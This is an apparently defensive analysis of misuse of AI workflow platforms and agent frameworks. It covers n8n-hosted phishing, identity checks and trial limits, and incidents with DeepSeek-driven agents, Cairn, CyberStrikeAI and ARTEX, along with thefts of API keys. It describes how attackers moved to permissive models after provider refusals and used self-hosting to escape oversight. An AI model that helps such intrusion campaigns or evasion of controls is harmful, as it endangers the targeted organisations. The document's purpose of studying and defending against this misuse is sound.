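Platforms could require proof of identity before a customer emails thousands of people. Some telephone and messaging companies already have a version of this rule. Deutsche Telekom's *Trial Mode* guide says customers can lift the restrictions on new accounts by adding a credit card and at least $5. Another company's help page, *Trial limitations overview*, says trial customers must upgrade before they can text people in the United States or Canada. They must also complete A2P 10DLC registration, through which American phone networks collect details of businesses that send texts from ordinary numbers.

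n8n's approach to trials is more relaxed. n8n's *How do I cancel my trial* advises people who want to return later to sign up for a new trial with a different email address. This is convenient for someone whose project is running late. It also suggests that a phisher whose trial n8n has closed could easily start another, unless n8n compares something besides the email address.

A payment card is fairly weak proof of identity. Stripe, a payments company, warns in *Free trial abuse* that abusers use prepaid and virtual cards that pass the first check, and that scripts can create thousands of trial accounts within hours. Checking passports or company records would be stricter, but it would delay honest customers, deter some, and leave the platform with sensitive documents to protect.

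Even a perfect identity check establishes only who the customer is. The dating-app studio that Anthropic banned was a business with employees, and it might well have passed one. Identity checks are useful against people who need many disposable accounts, and they make it easier to trace an offender afterwards. For most platforms, the best time to require one is probably when a customer first wants to contact many strangers, so that someone building an internal report would never have to complete it.

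### Limits on new accounts

n8n's *Try free then choose a plan* describes a 14-day trial with a limit of 1,000 executions. How far this restrains an abuser depends heavily on the workflow. Each visit to a webhook starts a run, so a trial account could display a fake OneDrive page about 1,000 times. But the payroll firm sends 5,000 emails in a single run, so 1,000 runs would produce five million, though its mail service would surely step in long before that.

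Limiting the number of messages would close this gap, but abusers can spread their work over many accounts. *Phisher Abuses LearnWorlds Trials to Send 13,000 Fake Notices* (Touil, 2026) describes a phisher who used 570 free trials of LearnWorlds, an online course platform, to send 13,000 false YouTube copyright notices from the company's mail servers, or about 23 per trial. According to Zoho's *Trial Plan*, the recruitment software Zoho Recruit allows each trial account 20 workflow emails. The same limit at LearnWorlds would still have let the phisher send 11,400 notices.

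Another Zoho rule would have worked much better. Trial customers can send email only to addresses registered to users in their own account. The payroll firm could still test its workflow on its own staff, but would have to pay before emailing any restaurants. That seems a small burden for an honest business, and it makes 570 free trials nearly worthless to a phisher. Hourly limits are a milder option. Telnyx, which sells phone services to developers, limits trial accounts to 10 outbound calls an hour and 100 a day, which at least gives its staff some time to notice a problem.

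A platform also has to watch the messages its own software sends. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* that attackers have delivered phishing as order confirmations, sign-up notices and bounce messages. A restriction on customers' workflows would miss these messages if the platform exempts its automatic notices.

### Separate domains for free users

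n8n's hosted accounts share one domain. If trial users had addresses on another domain, email filters could treat their links with more suspicion without affecting paying customers. Currently, a company that wants to protect its staff has a difficult choice. Talos advises against blocking whole domains because this would disrupt legitimate work, and instead suggests an alert when a computer contacts an automation platform that the company has not authorised.

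Security programs sometimes block a whole platform. In the forum thread *Can't login to cloud*, a user of Activepieces, another workflow platform, describes seeing only a white screen. The security program ESET had classified the platform's hosted service as a phishing site.

Separate domains would shift some of this harm onto honest trial users, whose booking forms might never reach their customers. Anyone who upgraded would also have to replace the old address wherever they had used it. Phishers who bought a subscription would get the trusted address, so the measure works only as well as the checks on payment. The main advantage of separate domains is that the platform does not need to read anyone's workflow.

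### Scanning hosted pages

The CAPTCHA might have stopped a scanner that followed the link in the OneDrive email. A webhook can also return different pages to different browsers, so an attacker can show something harmless to a security company. These tricks are common. Cloudflare, which worked with Microsoft in September 2025 to disrupt the phishing service RaccoonO365, found that the service's kits also used a CAPTCHA page and other defences against automated analysis.

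n8n would not have to approach the page as a visitor. It has the page's code and the workflow that decides which version to return, so it could examine both without solving the CAPTCHA. It would not have the malware, which the victim's browser fetched from another server, but it could compare that server's address with lists of known malicious sites. For pages on its own domain, a platform therefore seems much better placed than an outside scanner.

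Routine scanning means the company reads its customers' pages, some of which contain confidential information. It would also produce false alarms, because a business's internal tool with a genuine Microsoft login button could look like a phishing page. Staff would need to check before taking a page down.

The platform can instead wait for reports, which is less intrusive but lets some victims click first. Cloudflare scans reported pages automatically and passes inconclusive cases to staff, and it says it responds to reports of phishing it hosts in under an hour. Other companies can be far slower. In *What has to happen for Vercel to eliminate phishing pages*, dbabbitt-6465 (2025) complained that a security team's six reports to Vercel, a web host, were still pending after a month, by which time a phishing campaign may well have finished.

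### Review of shared templates

A bad template mainly endangers the person who copies it. Before a template appears in the platform's library, a reviewer could check it for code that steals a login session or sends data to an unexpected server. This review is useful because n8n's sandbox is imperfect. In the forum thread about the sandbox, one user posted a workflow that got around it and displayed the viewer's own cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. The demonstration was harmless because it did not send the cookies anywhere.

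Review would protect recipients much less. A reviewer would have no obvious reason to reject Khan's cold-email template, even though a scammer could use it. Removing all such templates would inconvenience legitimate marketers, and a scammer could still build the same workflow in an afternoon or get a copy elsewhere, since n8n users can download and reuse workflows.

Comparing workflows could be more useful after a platform has found a malicious one. If n8n confirmed that "monicasue" was serving malware, it could search its other hosted accounts for the same page or a very similar sequence of blocks. This might reveal a group of accounts like the 570 LearnWorlds trials, even if each had a different name and sent only a few emails. Some matches would be innocent copies of a popular template, so a person should review them before the platform closes any accounts.

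### Suspension

n8n and Zapier both reserve the right to suspend an account with or without notice. Acting without notice makes sense against a phisher, who could use a week's warning to collect more passwords. A mistake, however, can stop a business's invoices, customer support and sales emails all at once.

Two n8n users have described abrupt suspensions by Google. In *Project suspended for "Abuse Policy Violation" due to n8n testing loop*, a company says it was testing an appointment-booking chatbot when its workflow went into a loop and sent Google's Gemini model a rapid series of requests. Google suspended the company's cloud project for abuse. In *Google Cloud suspension for “abusive activity” while using n8n (Gmail API only)*, the other user quoted a notice about a breach of Google's terms and could not work out what had triggered it. Google may have information that these customers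 left out. Still, the first account is a plausible example of an accident that looks like misuse to a company counting requests, though n8n could have seen the loop in the workflow.

The platform can also disable a single webhook or email block and leave the customer's other workflows running while staff investigate. That would have taken down the fake OneDrive page as quickly as closing the account. If the page had turned out to be legitimate, the customer would have lost one page for a few hours. Closing the account makes more sense when the customer has built nothing else or replaces the disabled page.

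### What the platforms document

Outsiders can't easily establish how many platforms use such controls. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products, selected 30 and recorded 45 pieces of information about each. They relied on material that was public at the end of 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved. A second person reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

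Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. Across the 13 workflow products, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 69 of the 104 safety entries (66%), compared with 44% for chat products. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered safeguards as optional modules for customers to add, and there was little public information about any built-in protections. Four of the 30 products (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) can act without supervision but had no documented way for the user to stop them.

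A platform may have safeguards that it does not document publicly. In the Index, "None found" means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed the absence. n8n customers can switch off a workflow, so the finding about n8n may reflect gaps in its documentation or a narrower definition of a stop control. Companies also have a good reason to keep their fraud detection private, since fraudsters could use the details to evade it.

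The safety fields also relate only loosely to misuse by customers. They cover guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal tests, outside tests, benchmark results, programmes for reporting security flaws and known incidents. None covers checks on new customers, limits on bulk email or scanning of hosted pages. A platform could fill in all eight fields and still make it easy for a customer to host a fake OneDrive folder.

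Even the optional guardrails mainly benefit the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) introduces a guardrails module that can hide personal information and detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The payroll firm might well want this on a public chatbot, but a swindler who controls the workflow can leave the module out. The Index is therefore good evidence that workflow companies disclose little about safety, but weak evidence about how well they stop phishing.

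### When the model provider is also the platform

A company that runs both the model and the workflow can combine what it sees of each. OpenAI was in this position with Agent Builder, its canvas for building workflows on its own models. It could in principle examine the order of the steps, which Guru and colleagues find very revealing, as well as the text at each step.

Customers still controlled most of the published safeguards. The AI Agent Index entry for Agent Builder includes an optional guardrails block, a block for human approval and the ability to stop the agent at any time. It lists "None found" for six of the eight safety fields, including outside testing. The Index covers only information about the agent product itself, so OpenAI's extensive reports on its models do not count toward those fields.

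OpenAI closed Agent Builder on 30 November 2026, after announcing the decision in June. It recommends two replacements. The first, the Agents SDK, is a programming toolkit, and a workflow built with it can run on the customer's own servers. OpenAI would then still receive the requests to its models but might no longer hold the whole workflow. The second, Workspace Agents, is for people who would rather describe a task in words, and runs in OpenAI's cloud.

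OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents for teams on ChatGPT's business and education plans. They can run on a schedule, use connected apps and continue working when nobody is present. One example agent researches sales leads and drafts a personal email to each, which is close to what the payroll firm does. The customer can require the agent to ask permission before a sensitive step such as sending an email. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can restrict which tools people use and who may build agents. They can also inspect every agent's configuration and runs, and suspend agents.

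These controls could help an employer catch an employee running a scam from the company's account. They would do very little if the whole company was a scam, because the scammer would be the administrator. OpenAI would have to find the problem itself. Its announcement describes built-in protection against prompt injection but not how OpenAI looks for customers who misuse their agents. OpenAI does at least have the prompts, the connected tools and the record of runs in one place, and it does not have to ask another company which user was responsible.

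The advantage is smaller when the harm happens outside OpenAI's systems. Staufer and colleagues point out that every agent company has limited control over what happens in external tools. If a Workspace Agent sends its email through Gmail, Google still handles the delivery and the complaints. Owning the model would also not have helped much with the n8n phishing pages, because they did not need a model.

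Having one company provide both the model and the workflow platform also removes an independent check. When n8n runs a workflow that uses Claude, n8n may notice a suspicious page even if Anthropic saw nothing wrong with the text. If Anthropic mistakenly suspends an honest customer, they can connect another model and keep the workflow running, whereas a customer who gets both the model and the workflow from OpenAI could lose both at once.

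## Self-hosted tools and the outside services they depend on

If the phisher behind the fake OneDrive folder had run n8n on their own server, almost none of a hosted platform's controls would have applied. The company would have had no trial account to limit, no page to scan and no workflow to compare with others. It also could not have switched the workflow off, because self-hosted software keeps running without the company's approval.

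If the phisher had self-hosted n8n, though, the page would not have had the n8n address that email filters tend to trust. The phisher would also have needed a server and probably a domain name, and the companies that supply these can close an account.

Most self-hosted tools depend on other companies for a model, a means of finding or reaching their targets, and a machine to run on. Each supplier sees part of the activity, but the user can replace some suppliers within minutes.

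### One operator and 460 targets

In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw one such setup in unusual detail. A Chinese-speaking operator based in Zhuhai was running Hermes Agent, a free agent framework, which is software that lets a model use tools and choose its own next step. Installing Hermes Agent takes more skill than using n8n's canvas, but the user can then state a goal in ordinary words.

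The operator connected the framework to three outside services. A DeepSeek model made the decisions. FOFA, a search engine like Shodan for internet-connected systems, supplied possible targets. Telegram carried the operator's instructions.

In a session on 7 May, the agent first looked for servers running a product with a known security flaw. When that failed, it compared ten families of products and chose n8n as its target. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of those in China, checked the version on roughly 40 and found three that were out of date. It could not break into any of the three because their settings did not allow the attack. n8n had already published fixes for the flaws, but the owners of these servers had not installed them.

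The operator also attacked other systems by hand. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the automated and manual attacks. It confirmed that the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 notebook servers, which programmers use to write and run code in a browser. All 14 of these successes, about 3% of the targets, came from the manual work rather than the part the AI ran.

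Both totals may be too low, because the operator had attacked another list of systems and deleted it before the researchers could read it. Unit 42 also thinks the agent only narrowly failed, since servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to it. That seems fair, given what other attackers achieved with similar tools later in the year.

The investigation began with a mistake by the agent. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the operator's main folder, which put the operator's tools, target lists and session logs on the open internet.

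### What each service could have noticed

Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek, FOFA, GitHub, Telegram or the company hosting the operator's server. The table lists what each could probably have noticed and how hard it would have been for the operator to do without it.

| Stage | Service | What it could have noticed | How easily the operator could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and choosing targets | DeepSeek | The task, the results that the tools returned and the model's decisions | Easily. The operator had already set up other models. |
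| Finding servers | FOFA | Searches for every server running a particular product | Fairly easily, with another search engine |
| Obtaining attack code | GitHub, a site where programmers share code | Downloads of published code for known flaws | With some effort, if copies exist elsewhere |
| Giving instructions | Telegram | The operator's messages to the agent | Very easily |
| Contacting the targets | The server's host | Connections from one machine to many unrelated networks | Fairly easily, but the operator would have to set everything up again |

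DeepSeek could see the most activity because the framework had to keep returning results to the model to get the next step. DeepSeek's servers therefore received close to the whole sequence of steps, not just the text for one block. When this kind of tool is self-hosted, the platform can't see the activity, but the model provider can still see much of it.

The operator also tried OpenAI's services, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After repeated attempts, OpenAI disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign, before the researchers shared their findings. This is good evidence that a commercial provider can detect and act on misuse of a self-hosted tool without an outside tip.

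But it did not end the campaign. The operator relied mainly on DeepSeek and had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models. Unit 42 thinks the Western companies' controls probably pushed the operator towards the most permissive model. If so, a strict provider can keep its own model out of an attack but can't stop the attack as long as another capable provider is lax. An operator running an open-weight model on their own machines would not need any provider.

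FOFA saw less, though what it saw could suggest misuse. A customer who checks how many servers run each of ten products, then asks for the addresses of the servers running one of them, may be choosing a target or may be a researcher measuring how many organisations are exposed to a new flaw. FOFA would not see what the customer did with the list.

FOFA could close the customer's account or limit the number of results. A limit would have to be very strict to matter, because the agent needed only about 100 of the 25,209 addresses. Checking customers' identities before letting them automate searches seems more useful, since it would at least give investigators a name. The operator could have switched to a similar service, such as Shodan or Censys. Someone without any of these services can still scan the internet directly, but this takes longer and sends far more traffic from their own server,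 which the host might notice.

Restricting these search engines would also hinder the people who investigate attackers. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, October 2026) describes quick searches on Shodan and Censys that found more than 20 control panels probably belonging to criminals. Snorre, who works for the security company NorForge, ran the searches without the panel owners' permission, just as an attacker searches without a target's.

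### Messaging, email and the server's host

Telegram had much less evidence of misuse. Unit 42 could recover only one instruction from the 7 May session, the initial task. There may have been others, but a messaging company can detect very little when an agent can work for hours after one message. If Telegram had closed the account, the operator could have used another chat service or typed commands directly on the server.

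Messaging and email companies matter far more in fraud, because scammers use their services to reach victims. In the "Date Bait" scam, Telegram carried the conversations, which OpenAI mostly could not see. A messaging company that recognises such a scam can close the accounts and warn an AI company, as Meta did when it gave OpenAI a lead on the Russian-linked operation in Africa.

Suppose a swindler runs the payroll workflow on a self-hosted copy of n8n. They can send the 5,000 emails through a mail service with lax rules or through their own mail server, but they cannot choose the mail services that the restaurants use. Those services receive the messages and the complaints, and can block the sender for all their customers at once. To avoid them, the swindler would have to contact the restaurants another way, such as through website contact forms, which AkiraBot used to post its advertisements.

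The server's host knows which customer pays for the machine and can see where it connects, though it normally cannot read encrypted traffic. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA advises organisations to watch for sudden bursts of activity. A host could watch for the same bursts in outgoing traffic, when one customer's server contacts hundreds of unrelated networks. An authorised security firm's server may behave similarly, so complaints from the targets are better evidence of misuse than the traffic alone.

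The host can do more with one action than Telegram or FOFA can, because shutting down the server stops the agent and cuts the operator off from the stored tools and results. An operator with backups can rent another machine, probably on the same day, but even a short interruption may help a victim who is about to repair a flaw. The host has little incentive to investigate a customer who pays on time, and some hosts ignore complaints. If the operator uses a computer at home, only the internet provider is in a comparable position.

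### Cairn

By autumn 2026 attackers were using several free frameworks. CISA names five, including Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, and reports numerous incidents at American federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It adds that the frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses. However, attackers can now work faster and target more organisations.

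Cairn coordinates several AI agents that work from a starting point towards a goal. Users can give it many kinds of problem, and some have told it to break into websites. The largest operation Snorre found had 14 control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The attackers seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems.

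Attacks of this kind appear cheap. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives NorForge's totals as more than 1,200 attempts and more than 100 breached sites, at an estimated $5 per project. On those figures, about one attempt in 12 succeeded and each success cost about $60, so a model provider's ordinary charges would deter few attackers. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) attributes the abuse to at least three groups.

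Amazon's security researchers found another exposed Cairn server in September. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the server's operator was attacking universities in East Asia. One attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed. In another, the agents found an apparently unreported flaw, which the operator used against two universities. Amazon reported the flaw to the maintainers of the affected software, who fixed it. Amazon also worked with a government partner to notify the universities.

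*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November that, in a further campaign, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn to gain access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations. The DeepSeek agent's failure in May is therefore a poor guide to what these tools can now do.

Snorre reports that the group seemed to prefer one hosting network for the 14 panels. If that hosting company acted on a complaint, it might remove much of the operation in a day. A model provider might not be able to do the same, because the attackers could divide their requests among several models and accounts.

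### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is more specialised than Cairn. Its makers presented it as a tool for penetration testing, or attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Its GitHub page carried a notice restricting use to systems that users owned or had explicit authorisation to test. Because users host the tool themselves, its makers have no accounts to suspend if someone ignores the notice.

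The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an operation that the security company TrendAI analysed. The attackers divided the work among 44 agents and, in a short period in October, checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, including at least 16 in Japan. The Hacker News does not report how many of these checks led to a breach. TrendAI could not tell which AI models the attackers had used, so outsiders cannot tell which provider could have noticed.

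In a campaign that Kaspersky disclosed in November, attackers used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America and were able to take full control of a victim's network.

Researchers learned about many of these cases because someone had left a server open. That was true of the DeepSeek operator, the Cairn panels, the server that Amazon found and the three that TrendAI examined. Snorre saw no obvious state spying among the Cairn panels but assumes that state spies know how to secure theirs. The known cases probably overrepresent careless people, much as Anthropic's banned accounts overrepresent misuse that is easy to recognise. It is largely unknown how much careful attackers do with self-hosted tools.

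### Whether withdrawing a tool helps

The owner of a self-hosted tool cannot suspend a user, but it can stop distributing the software. ThreatBook, a China-based security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. On 26 November it removed the open-source version from GitHub, citing the tool's use in attacks, and kept a closed edition for verified enterprises only.

Before the removal, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, or separate copies that they could develop themselves, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Some independent forks remained available afterwards, and the number of copies on private machines is unknown.

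The developer of ARTEX, another free framework, had also withdrawn it a month and a half earlier, after security companies linked it to attacks on South Korean banks (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that a month after the withdrawal, researchers had found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet.

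That number is weaker evidence against withdrawal than it looks, because many of the installations may have dated from before the developer acted and some may have belonged to honest testers. Cox (2026) has more direct evidence in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, for which he spoke to several people who were still offering ARTEX in late November to anyone who wanted it. So a newcomer could still get the tool, though perhaps not as easily as before.

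The case for withdrawal rests mainly on unskilled users. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that these frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs, but attackers still need some. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint said that criminals were still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people were asking for tutors and offering to work for free in order to learn.

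Someone in that position benefits greatly from an official download with instructions and regular updates. After a withdrawal, they have to find a copy, decide whether to trust the stranger who supplied it, and solve problems without the developer's help. ThreatBook itself warned that forks might be unsafe. These difficulties would be minor for a skilled attacker.

Old copies may also become less useful as the software around them changes. But Cox notes that ARTEX users connect whichever model they prefer, so a copy not updated since October could still become more capable when its user connects a better model.

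Closing a framework can also shut out defenders. Snorre found many apparently legitimate security tests on the open Cairn panels, so honest professionals do use these frameworks. A large company may easily get verified for CyberStrikeAI's closed edition, but a student, a volunteer project or a small charity might not qualify or be able to afford it. These smaller users are also more likely than a criminal to stop using an unofficial copy when the owner warns them about it.

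ThreatBook has a commercial interest in the withdrawal, which leaves its own enterprise product as the official replacement, but its stated reason may still be true. The closed edition also restores some of the control that self-hosting removed, because the company can now check customers and refuse those it does not trust.

Withdrawal would probably have done more good before 1,300 people had forked the project. A developer who expects misuse can avoid this problem by vetting users from the first release. Withdrawal suits Cairn less well at any stage. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, who studied Cairn's use against online retailers, told Greig that it is a general-purpose tool with no internal structure for cybersecurity, so withdrawing it would also take it from people who use it for unrelated problems. The loss would be much greater for n8n, which businesses use mostly for routine office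 work.

Even the modest benefit for unskilled users may not last. Gray is watching for criminals to offer the frameworks as hosted, pay-per-use services. Buyers would not have to install anything, so many more people could carry out the attacks. Such services would also reintroduce a platform, with customer accounts, payments and servers that police could seize, though its owner would not want to report anyone.

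## What end users and their organisations can control

The end user chooses which accounts a workflow can reach and can switch the workflow off, whether it runs on n8n's servers or on a rented machine. How much this protects against misuse depends on who the end user is.

Suppose the payroll firm is a front for a swindler. He can leave out approval steps and the platform's optional guardrails. Contract terms that make him responsible for his emails may deter him if he has a real name and business to lose. But he will not report himself, so someone outside the firm has to catch him.

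Now suppose the firm is honest, but a salesperson changes the workflow so that customers' invoices carry his own bank details. The model provider would see ordinary invoices, and n8n would see a paying customer's usual workflow. The firm can detect the change much more easily because it knows its own account number.

The firm is also well placed to notice if its model key is stolen. Its requests normally come in one burst each morning, so a stream of midnight requests for a more expensive model should look odd. That helps only if somebody checks, and some organisations with capable technical staff have taken weeks to notice a theft.

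### Narrow permissions

The payroll workflow has to read one spreadsheet, update its status column and send emails, but it does not need to delete files or read the firm's inbox. If its credentials allow only the necessary actions, a dishonest employee or someone who steals them can do less with them.

In August 2026, an attacker tested a batch of older API keys from Zeabur, a cloud platform for running applications, and found one that belonged to a team administrator. Zeabur had not restricted these keys to particular operations or resources, and they never expired. The company acknowledges that the missing limits widened the damage.

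Test tools need narrow permissions too. Defang, which helps developers deploy software, had given an internal testing app more permissions than it needed (Defang, 2026). On 12 November an attacker used the app to publish code that Defang's production system trusted. The code copied the company's production credentials, which the attacker used to download its main database. Defang confirmed the theft 11 days later.

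Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse when the workflow needs permission for the same action that causes harm. A workflow that has to email 5,000 restaurants can also email them a fraudulent offer, and no connector setting will block the fraudulent emails while allowing the legitimate ones.

### An agent with its maker's access

Pillar Security's *Maker-Identity Inheritance in Low-Code Agents* describes how, when an administrator builds an agent in Copilot Studio, the agent keeps the administrator's access when other people use it. An ordinary employee can then trigger administrator-level operations without meaning to.

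The administrator at the payroll firm might want staff to be able to look up customers' accounts. She builds an agent, connects it to the customer database with her own login and shares it with the whole office. A junior salesperson, who normally cannot change records, asks the agent to tidy up the duplicates. The agent sends a command to delete 300 entries, and the database carries it out because the command comes from an administrator's login. The database log records the deletions under the administrator's name, although the salesperson made the request.

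The database had no grounds to block the request, because nothing in the request identified the junior salesperson. A dishonest employee could exploit this gap deliberately, and so could an outsider using prompt injection if the agent also reads customers' emails.

Pillar Security recommends that the agent act with the permissions of whoever is using it. The deletion would then fail, as it would if the salesperson opened the database himself. The company also recommends showing users whose access the agent has, and checking logs for requests that ran with another person's permissions.

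Running on the user's permissions does not work for a scheduled workflow, because nobody is using it when it starts at 5 a.m. The workflow needs its own login, limited to what the job requires. When the administrator leaves, the firm can then close her account without stopping the workflow, and the log separates her actions from the workflow's. The firm must also restrict who can edit the workflow, because anyone who can edit it can use its login.

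Pillar Security sells protection for AI systems, and its example is not a reported incident, so it does not show how common the fault is. The mistake seems easy to make, though, because the maker's own login is usually the one at hand.

### Approval before sending or paying

An organisation can require a person to approve each message or payment before it goes out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products, including programming tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and found that 15 use approval prompts while the agent is working.

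Wang and colleagues think that asking users to approve an agent's actions gives strong protection but quickly wears them out. One request to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of approval prompts. They compare this with browser security warnings. In older research, users clicked through more than 90% of those warnings without reading them.

The comparison is only indirect evidence, because Wang and colleagues surveyed products and papers and did not measure how carefully people review agents' requests. Someone approving a $20,000 payment may well take more care than someone dismissing a browser warning.

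The concern about the "always allow" button applies more directly to workflows. Each click saves the user some prompts but lets the agent do more without asking, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow the permissions again. Written rules could replace some prompts, but most people find formal rules hard to write, and one system that used a model to write them missed nearly 30% of the necessary rules.

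Approving every message is also impractical for the payroll firm, because 5,000 emails at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours. The manager could instead read 20 of them and check the sender, the link and the total number of emails. This would catch a fault that affects every email. But if only 50 were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 18% of the time. Approval therefore works better for rare, costly actions, such as the first payment to a new supplier.

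### The Indian warning about payments

Even a careful approver can approve a fraud if the records are false. In November 2026 India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that exploited this. The targets included banks, financial firms, technology companies that support government-linked payments, and platforms that pay suppliers or partners.

According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers changed business records or the settings that determine who approves what. They then sent money through the victims' legitimate payment processes without raising an alert.

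If an attacker replaces a supplier's account number in the firm's database, the approver sees an expected invoice from a known supplier, with an account number that matches the record. To catch the change, the approver needs information the attacker has not altered, such as a phone number from an old contract. CERT-In found weaknesses in independent verification, the review of changes to records, and reconciliation (comparing payments with what the organisation owed).

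These checks also have to happen quickly. CERT-In reported that in one campaign against Indian organisations, AI agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. A monthly reconciliation would probably come too late to stop the money from being taken.

CERT-In did not disclose how much money the attackers took or which organisations paid it. Another government body, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, described unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees at banks and other financial companies. CERT-In's warning is about business workflows in general, but a low-code workflow that pays every invoice marked "approved" would be vulnerable to the same trick.

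### Limits, logs and an inventory

Spending limits can cap the losses when someone steals LLM access and nobody notices. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had no such limit when an attacker stole one of its API keys in March. One of its researchers had put a dashboard for running agents on a personal cloud server, and a bug silently disabled the login check. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over the next three weeks (METR, 2026).

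Only METR knew which evaluations it was running, so it was best placed to recognise the theft. But its legitimate use was large and irregular, and its staff were used to strange error messages. The developer had supplied the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on keys of this type. METR eventually realised that the extra use did not come from an evaluation. The developer presumably bore the cost of the computing. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

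The payroll firm's use hardly varies, so it could set a much tighter limit. If its workflow normally costs $20 a day, a daily limit of $60 would keep the bill for three weeks of theft to $1,260. The limit would reduce the harm less than the bill, because at the estimated $5 that attackers spent on each Cairn project, $60 would still pay for a dozen attacks a day. A thief who used up the allowance early in the day would also stop the firm's own emails.

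Logs help the firm work out what happened if they are kept long enough. n8n's Starter plan keeps records for seven days, so they would be gone if the firm took as long as Defang did to confirm a theft. If a thief copied the model key and used it from another computer, the workflow's log would contain nothing unusual, and the firm would have to check the model provider's usage records.

The firm also needs an inventory of its workflows that lists the owner, connectors and keys of each. Otherwise nobody will know which logs to read or which limits to set. The inventory is hard to keep complete when any employee can build a workflow in an afternoon. METR's stolen key was on a researcher's personal server, and METR responded with clearer rules against putting its credentials on outside machines. A firm can also look for gaps, for example by comparing its inventory with the keys on its model provider's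 bill.

### Keys stolen from platforms

An end user's key can be stolen even if they make no mistake, because platforms store customers' keys to run their software. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. The attackers were looking for environment variables, the settings where developers often store keys, especially those that gave access to AI models. Thieves can easily make money from a stolen key because brokers resell such access.

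Read and McCarthy, who work for the security company Wiz, tracked one business's stolen key. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested it with a single request. Few requests followed over the next four days, apparently to check that the key still worked. The thieves then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, more than the payroll workflow would make in five months, before someone dealt with the key.

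Replacing the key within the first four days would have prevented nearly all of this misuse. Comparing activity with the owner's usual pattern of use would also have helped, though a few dozen small requests a day are easy to overlook.

The platform is often better placed than the customer to deal with the thefts themselves. At Railway, a cloud hosting company, an internal alert about unusual requests reached an engineer six and a half hours after the first successful attack. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attacker obtained stored variables from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* puts the resulting unauthorised AI use at roughly $740,000.

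*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped three further incidents in early November, but they were less alike than they first appeared.

Northflank, another hosting company, disclosed its breach on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), the first alert came from the software of Wiz, an outside security company, and Northflank's engineers reviewed it a minute later. The timeline in KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) shows that about two and a quarter hours after the alert, Northflank was telling customers to assume that the attackers had decrypted all their variables and to replace every key. Reports of misuse then came from customers, who said that strangers had used their AI keys. Northflank advised customers to check their AI providers' bills, which suggests that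 they saw the charges before Northflank did.

Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and AI agents for developers, disclosed on 1 November that an attacker had obtained environment variables from some customer organisations. In *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026) wrote that the company had blocked the attack and emailed the affected account owners. He did not say who had noticed the attack, whether anyone had used the stolen variables or who had paid.

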